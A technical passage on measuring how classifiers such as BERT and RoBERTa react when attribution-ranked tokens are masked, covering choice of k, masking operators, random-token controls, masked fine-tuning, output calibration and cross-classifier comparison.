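DeYoung and colleagues first set a separate count for each dataset in ERASER, equal to the average number of tokens that people had marked as evidence. This count is easy to compute, but it assumes that a classifier uses about as many words as a person, which may not be true of a classifier that relies on a shortcut. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) also object that the count is difficult to choose without human annotations and that scores based on different counts aren't comparable across datasets.

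Averaging the results of masking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens avoids having to choose a single percentage. It also gives the highest-ranked tokens the most weight, because a token in the top 1% is masked in all five altered texts, while a token ranked between 20% and 50% is masked in only one.

The same percentage can be a very different number of tokens across ERASER's datasets, whose average lengths range from 16 to 4,761 tokens. In the film reviews, which average 774 tokens, 1% is about eight tokens and 50% is 387. In a 16-token text, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the result depends on how the software rounds. If it rounds down, two of the five measurements compare the text with itself.

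These averages suit the joint drop but not $S_k$. For example, in a 774-token review, masking the top-ranked word might change the prediction by 0.60 while masking any other token has no effect. The joint drop is then 0.60 at every share, and so is its average. The corresponding average of $S_k$ is only about 0.02, because even the smallest share averages the one large change with seven zeros.

Published averages can also differ because papers divide the sum of the five drops by different numbers. DeYoung and colleagues divide by six because they include the unmasked text, whose drop is always zero, while Chan and colleagues divide by five. The review would score 0.50 by the first formula and 0.60 by the second.

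Another way to avoid choosing k is to alter every token a little. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which perturb each token in proportion to its attribution score instead of keeping or removing the whole token. The paper cites evidence that these are more robust than the usual versions. But the soft versions change all tokens at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any single word.

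### Masking until the label flips

The fourth rule does not require choosing k, because the score is the share of top-ranked tokens that must be masked to flip the label. Crothers and colleagues subtract the average share from 1 and call the result fidelity, so a high value means that masking few tokens was enough to flip the label.

The rule is informative when the label flips early. In one of their examples, a news headline about a vote to recall Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez, masking the single word "vote" changed the prediction from world news to business news. But the rule assumes that the label will eventually flip, and often it doesn't. Their fragment of a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", stays positive however many words they hide:

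| Word removed, in addition to those above | Probability of positive, masking | Probability of positive, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| "beautiful" | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| "images" | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| "solemn" | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| "The" | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| "and" | 0.948 | 0.946 |

Masking here means replacing a word with a symbol for unknown words. Deleting words produces the same rebound after three words as masking them. When only "words" is left, the classifier is about 95% confident that the fragment is positive, although it expresses no opinion.

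The flip rule gives the fragment the worst possible score, even though the ranking found the words whose removal lowered the probability most. With a fixed count, the result would depend on k, since masking the top-ranked words together lowers the probability by 0.274 at k = 3 but by only 0.043 at k = 5. An analyst who tried only k = 5 would conclude that these words barely matter.

Such cases are common. When Crothers and colleagues tested a BERT classifier, its prediction never flipped for 35% of the film reviews and 88% of the texts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments used in toxicity detection. This is often the right behaviour in toxicity detection, because hiding words in a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic.

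Texts whose label never flips can dominate the average. The film-review classifier had a fidelity of 49.1%, which means that flipping a label required masking 50.9% of the tokens on average. That average counts each text that never flipped as 100%. Without those texts, it would be about 24%, or three tokens of a typical review. The published figure is therefore a poor description of both the reviews that flip after a few words and those that never flip.

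The rule also distinguishes real explanations from random ones less reliably than comprehensiveness does. In Chan and colleagues' test with BERT, it scored the real explanation higher in 68% of pairs, compared with 77% for comprehensiveness. The rule also took more computation, averaging 79 classifier runs per IMDB review instead of five.

### Whole words instead of pieces

The count k should refer to whole words, even when the classifier splits them into pieces. *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (2022) gives the example of "undeniably", which BERT splits into "un", "deni" and "ably". If a classifier splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able" and the analyst masks only "able", the prediction may hardly change, and the whole word will seem unimportant.

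Research on training supports the assumption that a model can often reconstruct a word from its remaining pieces. Models like BERT learn by guessing hidden tokens, and *PMI-Masking* (2020) argues that hiding only one piece of a word makes this too easy. When the model can see the rest of "eigenvalue", guessing "igen" takes little understanding. *Difference-Masking* (2023) makes the same argument about "phosphates" and finds that hiding whole words instead of separate pieces during training raised the final score from 0.65 to 0.74 on one task and from 0.82 to 0.84 on another. These results concern how well models learn rather than how classifiers react to masking.

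Words split into several tokens also distort the count. If the three pieces of "unwatchable" take the first three places in the ranking, $S_3$ averages three weak tests of the same word, and no other word gets tested. This matters for finding shortcuts because names of people and films are often rare words, and rare words are the most likely to be split. It is therefore better to rank whole words. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* adds up the scores of a word's pieces, which favours words with many pieces. Using the highest score among the pieces avoids this.

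The same problem can affect phrases. *PMI-Masking* extends the argument to words that usually occur together, such as the parts of a full name. Masking "Steven" but leaving "Spielberg" hides very little, so if the top-ranked words include part of a name, it makes sense to mask the full name as one unit.

### Reporting the whole curve

Because any single k leaves out some information, it is best to report $S_k$ and $J_k$ for every k up to some limit, such as 10. This takes little compute because $S_1$ to $S_{10}$ all use the same ten single-word tests. With the original run and the joint drops, the total is 20 runs per text. Researchers who compare attribution methods already use whole curves. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, deletes tokens from the most relevant down and then from the least relevant up, and reports the area between the two curves.

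The shape of the $S_k$ curve helps distinguish the cases in the first table. If the classifier depends on one word and the ranking puts it first, $S_k$ falls in proportion to 1/k, halving from k = 1 to k = 2. If many words contribute equally, the curve is flat. If the curve rises, a lower-ranked word had a larger effect than the average of the words above it, so the ranking contains an error that a single value of k might not have revealed.

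If a report has room for only one value of k, the analyst should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise the analyst could easily pick a small k to make a classifier look fragile or a large k to make it look robust. The sweep in GPS from 5 to 50 words can't determine which k to use, because it was designed to detect manipulated texts.

A concentration measure summarises how unevenly the effect is spread over the words. Let $d_i$ be the absolute change in probability when word $i$ is masked alone. The simplest measure is the largest change divided by the sum of the changes:

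$$C = \frac{\max_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a similar ratio, the top-k tokens' share of the total positive attribution, to describe features inside a language model. In the invented 20-token texts, C is 1 when one token matters, 0.33 when three matter equally and 0.05 when all twenty matter equally. C therefore distinguishes between texts that have the same $S_{20}$ of 0.03.

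The other option is entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) applies it to attribution scores, and the same formula works for measured changes. With $q_i = d_i / \sum_j d_j$ as each word's share of the total,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one word accounts for the whole effect and $\ln k$ if all k words contribute equally. The quantity $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally influential words that would produce the same entropy. In the invented texts it is 1, 3 or 20. In the review "The plot drags but Streep is superb", where the changes were 0.35, 0.06 and 0.06, C is 0.74 and $e^H$ is 2.1.

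Entropy uses all the changes, while C depends only on the largest change and the total. If two words each account for half the effect, C is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if one word accounts for half and ten others for 5% each, but $e^H$ is 2 in the first case and 6.3 in the second.

Both measures are sensitive to small background changes, especially in long texts. Suppose one word moves the prediction by 0.60 and every other word moves it by 0.01. In a 20-word text C is 0.76, but in a 200-word text it is only 0.23, because the 199 small changes add up to 1.99. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't solve the problem. The result is 0.42 for the short text and 0.87 for the long one, which wrongly suggests that the effect in the long text is spread almost evenly. It's better to use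 the same number of top-ranked words in every text. With ten words, C is 0.87 in both.

The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, is a third option. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses it to measure how concentrated attributions are. It can disagree with entropy, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* found with images. One method's attribution maps had a few extremely large values on a noisy background and scored as concentrated on the Gini index. Another method's maps lacked such peaks but had a quieter background, and they scored better on entropy.

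A concentration measure can't replace $S_k$ because it ignores the size of the changes. If masking three words changes the probability by 0.0035, 0.0006 and 0.0006, C is 0.74, the same as for the review about Streep, even though none of the words has any practical effect on the prediction.

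## Choosing the replacement and running a control

A classifier can't process a text with a gap in it. An analyst who hides a token must either replace it or close the gap, and the classifier responds to this change as well as to the loss of the word. $S_k$ can therefore change with the masking operator even if the ranking and $k$ stay the same.

The table shows what happens to the word "superb" in the invented review "The plot drags but Streep is superb".

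| Operator | What follows "Streep is" | What it leaves in | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | a symbol meaning "hidden token" | position and length | a symbol missing from the classifier's training data |
| Unknown-word symbol | a symbol meaning "word not in the vocabulary" | position and length | a hint that the word was rare |
| Deletion | nothing | no trace of the word | a broken sentence, with later words moved up |
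| Word sampled from a language model | "great" | often the same opinion | new evidence, if the guess is wrong |
| Word taken from another text | "Tuesday" | length | nonsense, or evidence for some class |

With every masking method, the rest of the sentence still carries information about the hidden word. After "drags but", a reader expects praise, and a classifier may also predict positive sentiment from those words.

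**Mask symbols** suit models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to predict the tokens these symbols hide. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that this training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and that a model is likely to lose what it learned about the symbol when later trained as a classifier on unmasked text. Models such as GPT-2, which were trained to predict the next token, have no mask symbol. Basu and Chakraborty tried other symbols in GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews, and measured how often the tokens ranked highest by attention outperformed randomly chosen ones. This happened 59.8% of the time with deletion, but only 12.9% with an unknown-word symbol and 13.4% with a padding symbol. They concluded that symbols make such models produce degenerate output, and used other operators for the rest of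 their work.

**Deletion** works with any model, but it can create a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. If an analyst deletes "not" from "The film is not good", the classifier should change its prediction, so the change isn't evidence of a damaged input or a shortcut. Deletion also shifts every later token by one position. Attention masking, a variant for attention-based networks, avoids this shift by leaving the token in place and preventing the rest of the network from using it.

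**Sampling from a language model** produces the most natural texts but tends to restore the evidence that the analyst wanted to remove. Suppose a language model fills the gap after "Streep is" with praise in eight of ten draws and with criticism in the other two. The classifier gives each text with praise a 0.90 probability of being positive, and each text with criticism 0.20. The average is 0.76, so the probability falls by 0.14, compared with 0.35 in the original example. The smaller figure measures how much "superb" adds to what the rest of the sentence already suggests, rather than the effect of losing the word. The method works better for names, because a language model will often replace one director's name with another's, which removes the suspect word and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

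Sampling is slow. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, ten draws worked at least as well as 25, 50 or 100, but the method still took over ten times as long as the alternatives. With ten draws per token, $S_5$ needs 51 classifier runs instead of six, plus the language model runs.

**Words from other texts** keep the text the same length without restoring the lost meaning, but a borrowed word may itself point to a class. Basu and Chakraborty therefore excluded words that indicate a label, but their list for news articles blocked no topical words, leaving 18 available as replacements. When they checked 490 altered texts, 3.7% contained a word that should have been excluded. The results for those texts differed from the rest by three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

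### Damage and lost evidence

Replacing a word with a symbol, or deleting it, may produce a text unlike those the classifier was trained on (an out-of-distribution input). The prediction may then change because the text is damaged, not because the word is missing. This probably happened when a padding symbol replaced a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on things the model did not learn, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. One could still treat the classifier's reaction as a fact about the classifier, and they accept that for a single trained model, there is no doubt that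 replacing the tokens caused the change.

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in training. Suppose the model gives this symbol a 0.90 probability of being positive. If it gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, masking the word changes the probability by 0.05. If it gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, masking the word changes the probability by 0.85. The model learned both words equally well, and the difference between the two scores comes entirely from its arbitrary response to the symbol. Training the same model again from another random start could reverse which score is larger.

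Crothers and colleagues measured how masking changes the internal representations of texts in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They averaged the output of the second-to-last layer over all the tokens of a text, which gives 768 numbers per text, then replaced the top-ranked tokens with the unknown-word symbol and repeated the measurement. As they masked more tokens, the average representation of the masked texts moved further from that of the original texts. The masked texts' representations also became more alike, since the texts increasingly consisted of the same symbol.

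In two-dimensional maps of these representations, masking two tokens moved short film reviews far from the region that ordinary reviews occupy, but had a relatively minor effect on the longer Wikipedia comments. This casts more doubt on $J_k$ than on $S_k$, which never hides more than one token. The maps compress 768 dimensions into two, so distances on them are only a rough guide. Because Crothers and colleagues masked the most important tokens, part of the movement may also reflect the loss of the sentiment those tokens carried. Mapping the same texts with random tokens masked would help to separate this effect from that of masking itself.

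Hase and colleagues compared operators more directly. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two tasks, classifying the sentiment of short film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every operator hid the same proportions of randomly chosen tokens, they attributed any difference in accuracy to the replacement rather than to the lost information.

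The mask symbol and attention masking did best. The better of the two beat the third-best operator by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Replacing the embedding with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on film reviews. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on the same reviews. Sampling from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

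The poor result for sampling is less informative than it looks. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues hid ten different random selections of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction, but for sampling they used only one selection to save computation. A majority vote recovers some of the information that any one selection hides, so it probably raised the accuracy of the other four. Sampling can also lower accuracy without producing a strange text. If a language model replaces "terrible" with "great", the sentence is still ordinary, and a classifier that calls it positive is correct.

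For BERT-like classifiers, the mask symbol or attention masking is a reasonable main operator. The evidence comes from texts with at least a fifth of their tokens hidden, and the operators probably differ less when only one token is hidden.

### Two operators and 50 random sets

Basu and Chakraborty's *ICE* shows how much the choice of operator can change a conclusion. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek) on four English tasks, with 500 texts from each. The tasks were sentiment in short film reviews, sentiment in long ones, inference between sentences, and the topics of news articles. They ranked tokens by attention or by gradient, kept the top 20%, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts.

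The score is the share of the original prediction that survives. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score on the full text, $s(x_r)$ for its score when only the selected tokens $r$ remain intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ for its score on an empty text:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which scores 0.78 for positive, while an empty text scores 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so those two words retain 0.22 of the original 0.28 difference, or 79%. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them gives 0.61, so the two words retain only 39%.

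Neither percentage means much until it is compared with the result for other words. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty therefore drew 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the selected set, and treated them the same way. The win rate is the share of random sets that the selected tokens beat. In the illustration, it is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement words. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence for an explanation and one below 50% as worse than random.

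Seven models and four tasks give 28 comparisons for attention. In five of them, changing the operator moved the win rate across the 55% threshold:

| Model and task | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |

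The last row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points. An analyst who deleted tokens would conclude that attention identifies the ones Llama 3.2 relies on, while one who substituted replacement words would conclude that picking tokens at random works better.

Such a large gap is unusual, since the median across all 28 comparisons is about 3 points and only three gaps are above 20. Some of the crossings may be due to chance. The 95% intervals that Basu and Chakraborty print for a few other configurations extend 2 to 6 points on either side, which is enough to put LFM2's 57.0% on the other side of the threshold. GPT-2 classified only 52% of short reviews correctly with the standard instruction, hardly better than guessing, so we can learn little from its win rates about a classifier that works. Its win rate for attention on those reviews ranged from 43% to 73% depending on how the instruction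 was worded.

Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short reviews, but replacing words gave higher rates on long reviews for most of the models. This may be because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a severely damaged text, whereas replacement keeps its length.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. In some reviews, the gradient ranking for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous" and "witty". But nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and are more fairly described as no better than random. An analyst who reported only the raw scores would not have noticed that any of the 18 had failed to beat random.

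These results do not carry over directly to $S_k$. ICE measures how well the classifier performs on the 20% of tokens it keeps, while $S_k$ measures the effect of removing one token from an otherwise intact text. ICE's inputs are therefore far more damaged, so its results can vary more between operators. A ranking can also do well on one test and badly on the other, as gradients did in ERASER.

Basu and Chakraborty report one comparison based on removal, which is closer to $J_k$, but it removes whole steps of a model's written reasoning instead of tokens. Comprehensiveness and the win rate led to opposite verdicts in 44% of cases, and comprehensiveness was the favourable one in nearly all of them. For one model judging film reviews, removing the selected steps gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the selected steps beat only 20% of random selections, since removing almost any steps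 had a large effect.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results under at least two operators. For a BERT-like classifier, the mask symbol and deletion are practical because neither requires a second model. For a GPT-like classifier, deletion and words from other texts are better. If $S_k$ is 0.15 with one operator and 0.14 with the other, the choice of operator hardly matters. If it is 0.15 and 0.04, the analyst should report both figures and look at the texts where the two operators' results differ most.

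### The random-token control

A random-token control makes the same measurement on randomly chosen tokens, equal in number to the top-k tokens. If masking any token at all moves the prediction by 0.03, then a score of 0.04 is no sign of dependence on particular words. The quantity of interest is the excess over the control:

$$\text{excess}_k(x) = S_k(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in R} \left| p(x) - p(x_{\setminus i}) \right|$$

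Here $R$ is a set of k tokens drawn at random from those outside the top k. The analyst should repeat the draw and average the results.

In the review about Streep, $S_3$ is 0.157 and four words remain outside the top three. Suppose that masking them one at a time changes the probability by these amounts:

| Masked | Change |
|---|---|
| "The" | 0.01 |
| "plot" | 0.05 |
| "Streep" | 0.02 |
| "is" | 0.04 |

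The mean is 0.03, so the excess is 0.157 − 0.03 = 0.127. Most of the score remains, and nearly all of it comes from "superb".

If the analyst drew the random tokens from all seven words, the control would sometimes include "superb" itself, which would raise the control's average to 0.084 and lower the excess to 0.072. This problem mainly affects short texts, where the influential words make up a large share of the total.

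The control for $S_k$ takes less compute than the one in ICE. Because $S_k$ masks each token separately, the average over all possible random sets equals the average over the remaining tokens, so masking each of them once gives the exact value. For a long review, a random sample of 20 or 30 tokens should be enough. The control for $J_k$ requires masking whole sets together, so 50 sets take 50 extra runs per text.

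### Matching the random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty matched their random sets in number only. This makes the control too lenient, because the two groups contain different kinds of words. An attribution method tends to rank adjectives, nouns and names highly, while a random draw from an English sentence often yields "the", "of" or a comma. Losing an adjective may disturb a sentence more than losing an article, whether or not the classifier depends on that adjective. Removing a rare word may also disturb the network more or less than removing a common one.

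The analyst can reduce the problem by comparing each top-ranked word with a random word of the same part of speech and similar frequency, such as one adjective with another. A seven-word review will rarely contain a match, so the analyst can instead pool the reviews and compare the average change from masking top-ranked adjectives with the average change from masking lower-ranked adjectives of similar frequency in other reviews of about the same length. An analyst who masks whole words must also do so in the control.

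Matching can overcorrect in sentiment analysis, where most adjectives carry some opinion. Masking control words such as "dull", "charming" and "clever" will have large effects, and subtracting them removes some real dependence along with the damage caused by masking. The matched excess is therefore a cautious estimate, and reporting it next to the unmatched excess gives a range.

Even a well-matched control measures more than damage, because random tokens also carry evidence, especially if the classifier draws on the whole text. If twenty words each move the prediction by 0.03, the control is also 0.03 and the excess is zero, even though every word contributes. The excess measures how much more the top-ranked words matter than the others, so the analyst should always report $S_k$ and the control alongside it.

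### Giving an interval

The excess for a single text is noisy, so the average over a collection needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap. The analyst computes the excess for every text, then repeatedly draws a sample of the same number of texts with replacement and averages their excesses. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. The analyst resamples whole texts rather than tokens because tokens from the same text are not independent. For example, if 400 reviews have a mean excess of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval runs from about 0.030 to 0.070.

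Testing each text separately is less useful. ICE gives each text a p-value based on how many of its M random sets do at least as well as the selected tokens:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{M + 1}$$

Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets for BERT, so p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.0099. They then applied a standard correction for testing many texts at once. With 500 texts and their settings, no text can be significant after this correction unless at least 50 reach the minimum p. That may explain why exactly 0% of texts are significant in most of their BERT results, while the figure is above 10% in all the others. An interval for the whole collection avoids this problem.

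### Training the classifier on masked texts

A control estimates the damage from masking and subtracts it. The other approach is to reduce the damage, for instance by training the classifier on masked texts. Madsen and colleagues call their version masked fine-tuning. They leave half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they pick a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. The texts used to decide when to stop training also include a masked copy.

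RoBERTa models trained in this way on 16 datasets, with five runs for each, lost no accuracy on unmasked text. When every token is masked, the only information left is the length of the text, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary classifiers did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning matched it.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked texts had become in-distribution for the model. They compared its internal activations on a masked text with those on held-out texts that had random tokens masked. The test generally flagged masked texts as out-of-distribution after ordinary training, but rarely after masked fine-tuning. As they note, this kind of test can detect out-of-distribution inputs but can't prove that inputs are in-distribution.

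The extra training was about twice as long. On synthetic reasoning tasks, some runs of the larger model failed to converge, three out of five in the worst case.

A bigger problem is that the procedure produces a different classifier. Madsen and colleagues intend people to deploy the version trained with masking, in which case the test does examine the model in use. For an analyst assessing an existing classifier, the procedure is as unhelpful as retraining in ROAR. The training may also change the property that $S_k$ measures. If "superb" is often masked during training, the classifier may learn to rely more on the other words, so its $S_k$ may fall because it uses more of the text.

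Hase and colleagues used a similar method, adding a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden. The accuracy lost when tokens were hidden then shrank by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Comprehensiveness also fell, and for a question-answering dataset the highest value that a random search could find dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues take this drop as a sign of how much unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier figure. But the retrained models may also have depended less on any small group of tokens, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

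When masked fine-tuning varies the masking rate evenly between 0% and 100%, very few training copies of a 100-token text have only one token hidden. An analyst who plans to report only $S_k$ would probably do better to mask one or a few tokens at a time in training, which also changes the classifier less.

### Correcting the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier as it is and correct its output on masked inputs. Their method, MCal, takes the logits $z$, the raw scores behind the probabilities, and applies a simple transformation:

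$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For two classes, $W$ has four numbers and $b$ has two. The analyst fits them on pairs of intact and masked texts so that the corrected output on the masked text matches the class predicted for the intact one. Fitting takes seconds. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, because the effect of masking grows with the share of hidden features.

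The MCal paper measures the bias caused by masking by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs. A model that calls almost everything healthy when parts of a scan are hidden has a strong bias. On a set of chest X-rays, MCal reduced this measure of bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining on masked images. The paper also tests MCal on tables of patient data and on a language model answering medical exam questions, and accuracy did not fall.

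MCal has a serious drawback for measuring $S_k$. When masking "superb" lowers the probability of positive, much of the drop may be a real loss of evidence. But MCal is fitted to reproduce the intact text's prediction, positive, on the masked text too, which pushes the probability back up. This fit doesn't separate lost evidence from damage caused by the mask, so it will tend to remove the effects of both. Sridhar and colleagues report that corrected models have lower "sensitivity", their name for $J_k$, and interpret this as greater robustness, but some reduction is to be expected from the way they fit the correction.

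Masking only one token makes this worse. Nearly all the masked texts then keep their predicted class, and the fit can continue to improve by pushing every probability closer to 0 or 1. That would lower $S_k$ through saturation alone. The analyst could prevent this by limiting the size of the correction, but MCal seems better suited to heavily masked texts, where the main problem is a general drift towards one class. MCal also needs the logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

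### Hiding part of a token

Soft masking reduces the damage by hiding only part of a token. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. In their soft version of comprehensiveness, the share set to zero roughly matches the token's attribution score, so a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers, and only a token with a score of 1 loses them all.

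They compared the soft and ordinary versions on four datasets with five attribution methods, counting how often each measure rated a real explanation above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher in 52.9% of pairs on average, and ordinary comprehensiveness in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did clearly better, but even the highest of the four figures is little more than half. Chan and colleagues had found a much higher figure for ordinary comprehensiveness with BERT, so such results depend heavily on the set-up.

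An analyst could adapt the idea to $S_k$ by setting half of one token's numbers to zero and leaving the other tokens unchanged. This would probably do less damage than inserting a mask symbol, but it would measure the effect of weakening a word, which may be much smaller than the effect of removing it.

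## Comparing the scores of two classifiers

If classifier A has a token-masking sensitivity of 0.15 and classifier B has one of 0.05, B appears to depend less on single words. Researchers often make such comparisons using related measures. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC between models.

The conclusion may be wrong even if both scores are correct. B's probabilities may lie closer to 0 and 1, or B may react less to the mask symbol. Randomness in training may have made B unusually insensitive. The attribution method may also suit A better, so the analyst never masks the words that matter most to B.

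### Eight classifiers on four datasets

Crothers and colleagues show how much masking scores can differ between classifiers with similar accuracy. They used eight ready-made classifiers from TCAB, a public benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, with one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. The datasets were short film reviews, Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, the Civil Comments collection, and tweets about climate change. For about 200 texts per classifier, they ranked the tokens by integrated gradients and replaced them with the unknown-word symbol, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted label changed.

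If the label of text $j$ changes once $C_j$ of its $N_j$ tokens are hidden, the fidelity of model $m$ over $K$ texts is

$$\text{Fidelity}(m) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{C_j}{N_j}$$

A text whose label never changes counts as fully masked, so its ratio is 1. The table gives fidelity as a percentage. Macro F1 measures accuracy, giving each class equal weight. The last column is calculated from the two before it and covers only the texts whose label flipped.

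| Dataset and model | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Label never flips | Tokens masked before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia, BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
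| Climate tweets, BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets, RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

The two Wikipedia classifiers are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. When BERT's label flipped, it took hiding two thirds of the comment on average. RoBERTa's label rarely flipped, but when it did, hiding 16% of the tokens was enough. BERT's higher fidelity therefore doesn't show that it depends more on a few words.

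About 91% of the Wikipedia comments in the benchmark's validation set are harmless. If the sample had a similar mix, at least four fifths of it must have been harmless comments that BERT called toxic after enough masking. Since hiding words rarely makes a comment toxic, these flips probably reflect mostly how BERT treats a text made up largely of unknown-word symbols. RoBERTa's few flips could mostly be toxic comments whose insults were masked. Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's low fidelity may be a merit here, because an attacker can't easily change the label by removing words.

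Crothers and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training raises faithfulness scores, as small earlier experiments by Yoo and Qi had suggested. Adversarial training means training a classifier on texts that an attacker has altered to fool it. They retrained each of the eight classifiers against four kinds of attack, which gave 32 new classifiers. Each training set was half ordinary text and half attacked text. The table shows fidelity on ordinary text, with the range over the four attacks.

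| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |

On attacked text, fidelity rose in 13 of the 32 cases and fell in 19. Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. The results on ordinary text are more consistent. Fidelity rose in all 16 toxicity cases and moved by less than four points in the other 16. One possible reason for the rise is that attackers in toxicity detection usually disguise toxic comments as harmless ones. A classifier trained on these attacks may learn to treat damaged text as toxic, and would then switch its label for harmless comments to toxic sooner as tokens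 are masked. In that case, the rise has little to do with dependence on single words.

### Differences in confidence

Suppose classifier B is a copy of classifier A with every log-odds value multiplied by three. Both make the same decision on every text and give the words the same relative weights, but B is much more confident. The table shows the effect of masking one word of a review.

| | Intact | Masked | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds |
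|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.900 | 0.768 | 0.132 | 1.00 |
| Classifier B | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.025 | 3.00 |

A looks five times as sensitive as B when the change is measured in probability, but B looks three times as sensitive as A when it is measured in log-odds. Both readings are misleading, because the word accounts for about 46% of the log-odds in each classifier. Log-odds remove the effect of saturation within one classifier, but they don't put two classifiers on the same scale.

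Higher confidence can also raise $S_k$. If masking a different word lowers A's log-odds by 3.20, which is enough to flip the label, the probability falls by 0.63 in A and by 0.95 in B. The direction of the error therefore depends on how much masking the influential words changes the log-odds.

The analyst can correct for this by dividing one classifier's logits by a constant, chosen so that both classifiers have the same average confidence on intact texts. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, doesn't change any predicted label. Dividing B's logits by three gives A's logits. Real classifiers rarely differ only by a constant factor, so the analyst should also compare them on texts to which both give similar probabilities, for example between 0.80 and 0.95.

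### Different reactions to the mask symbol

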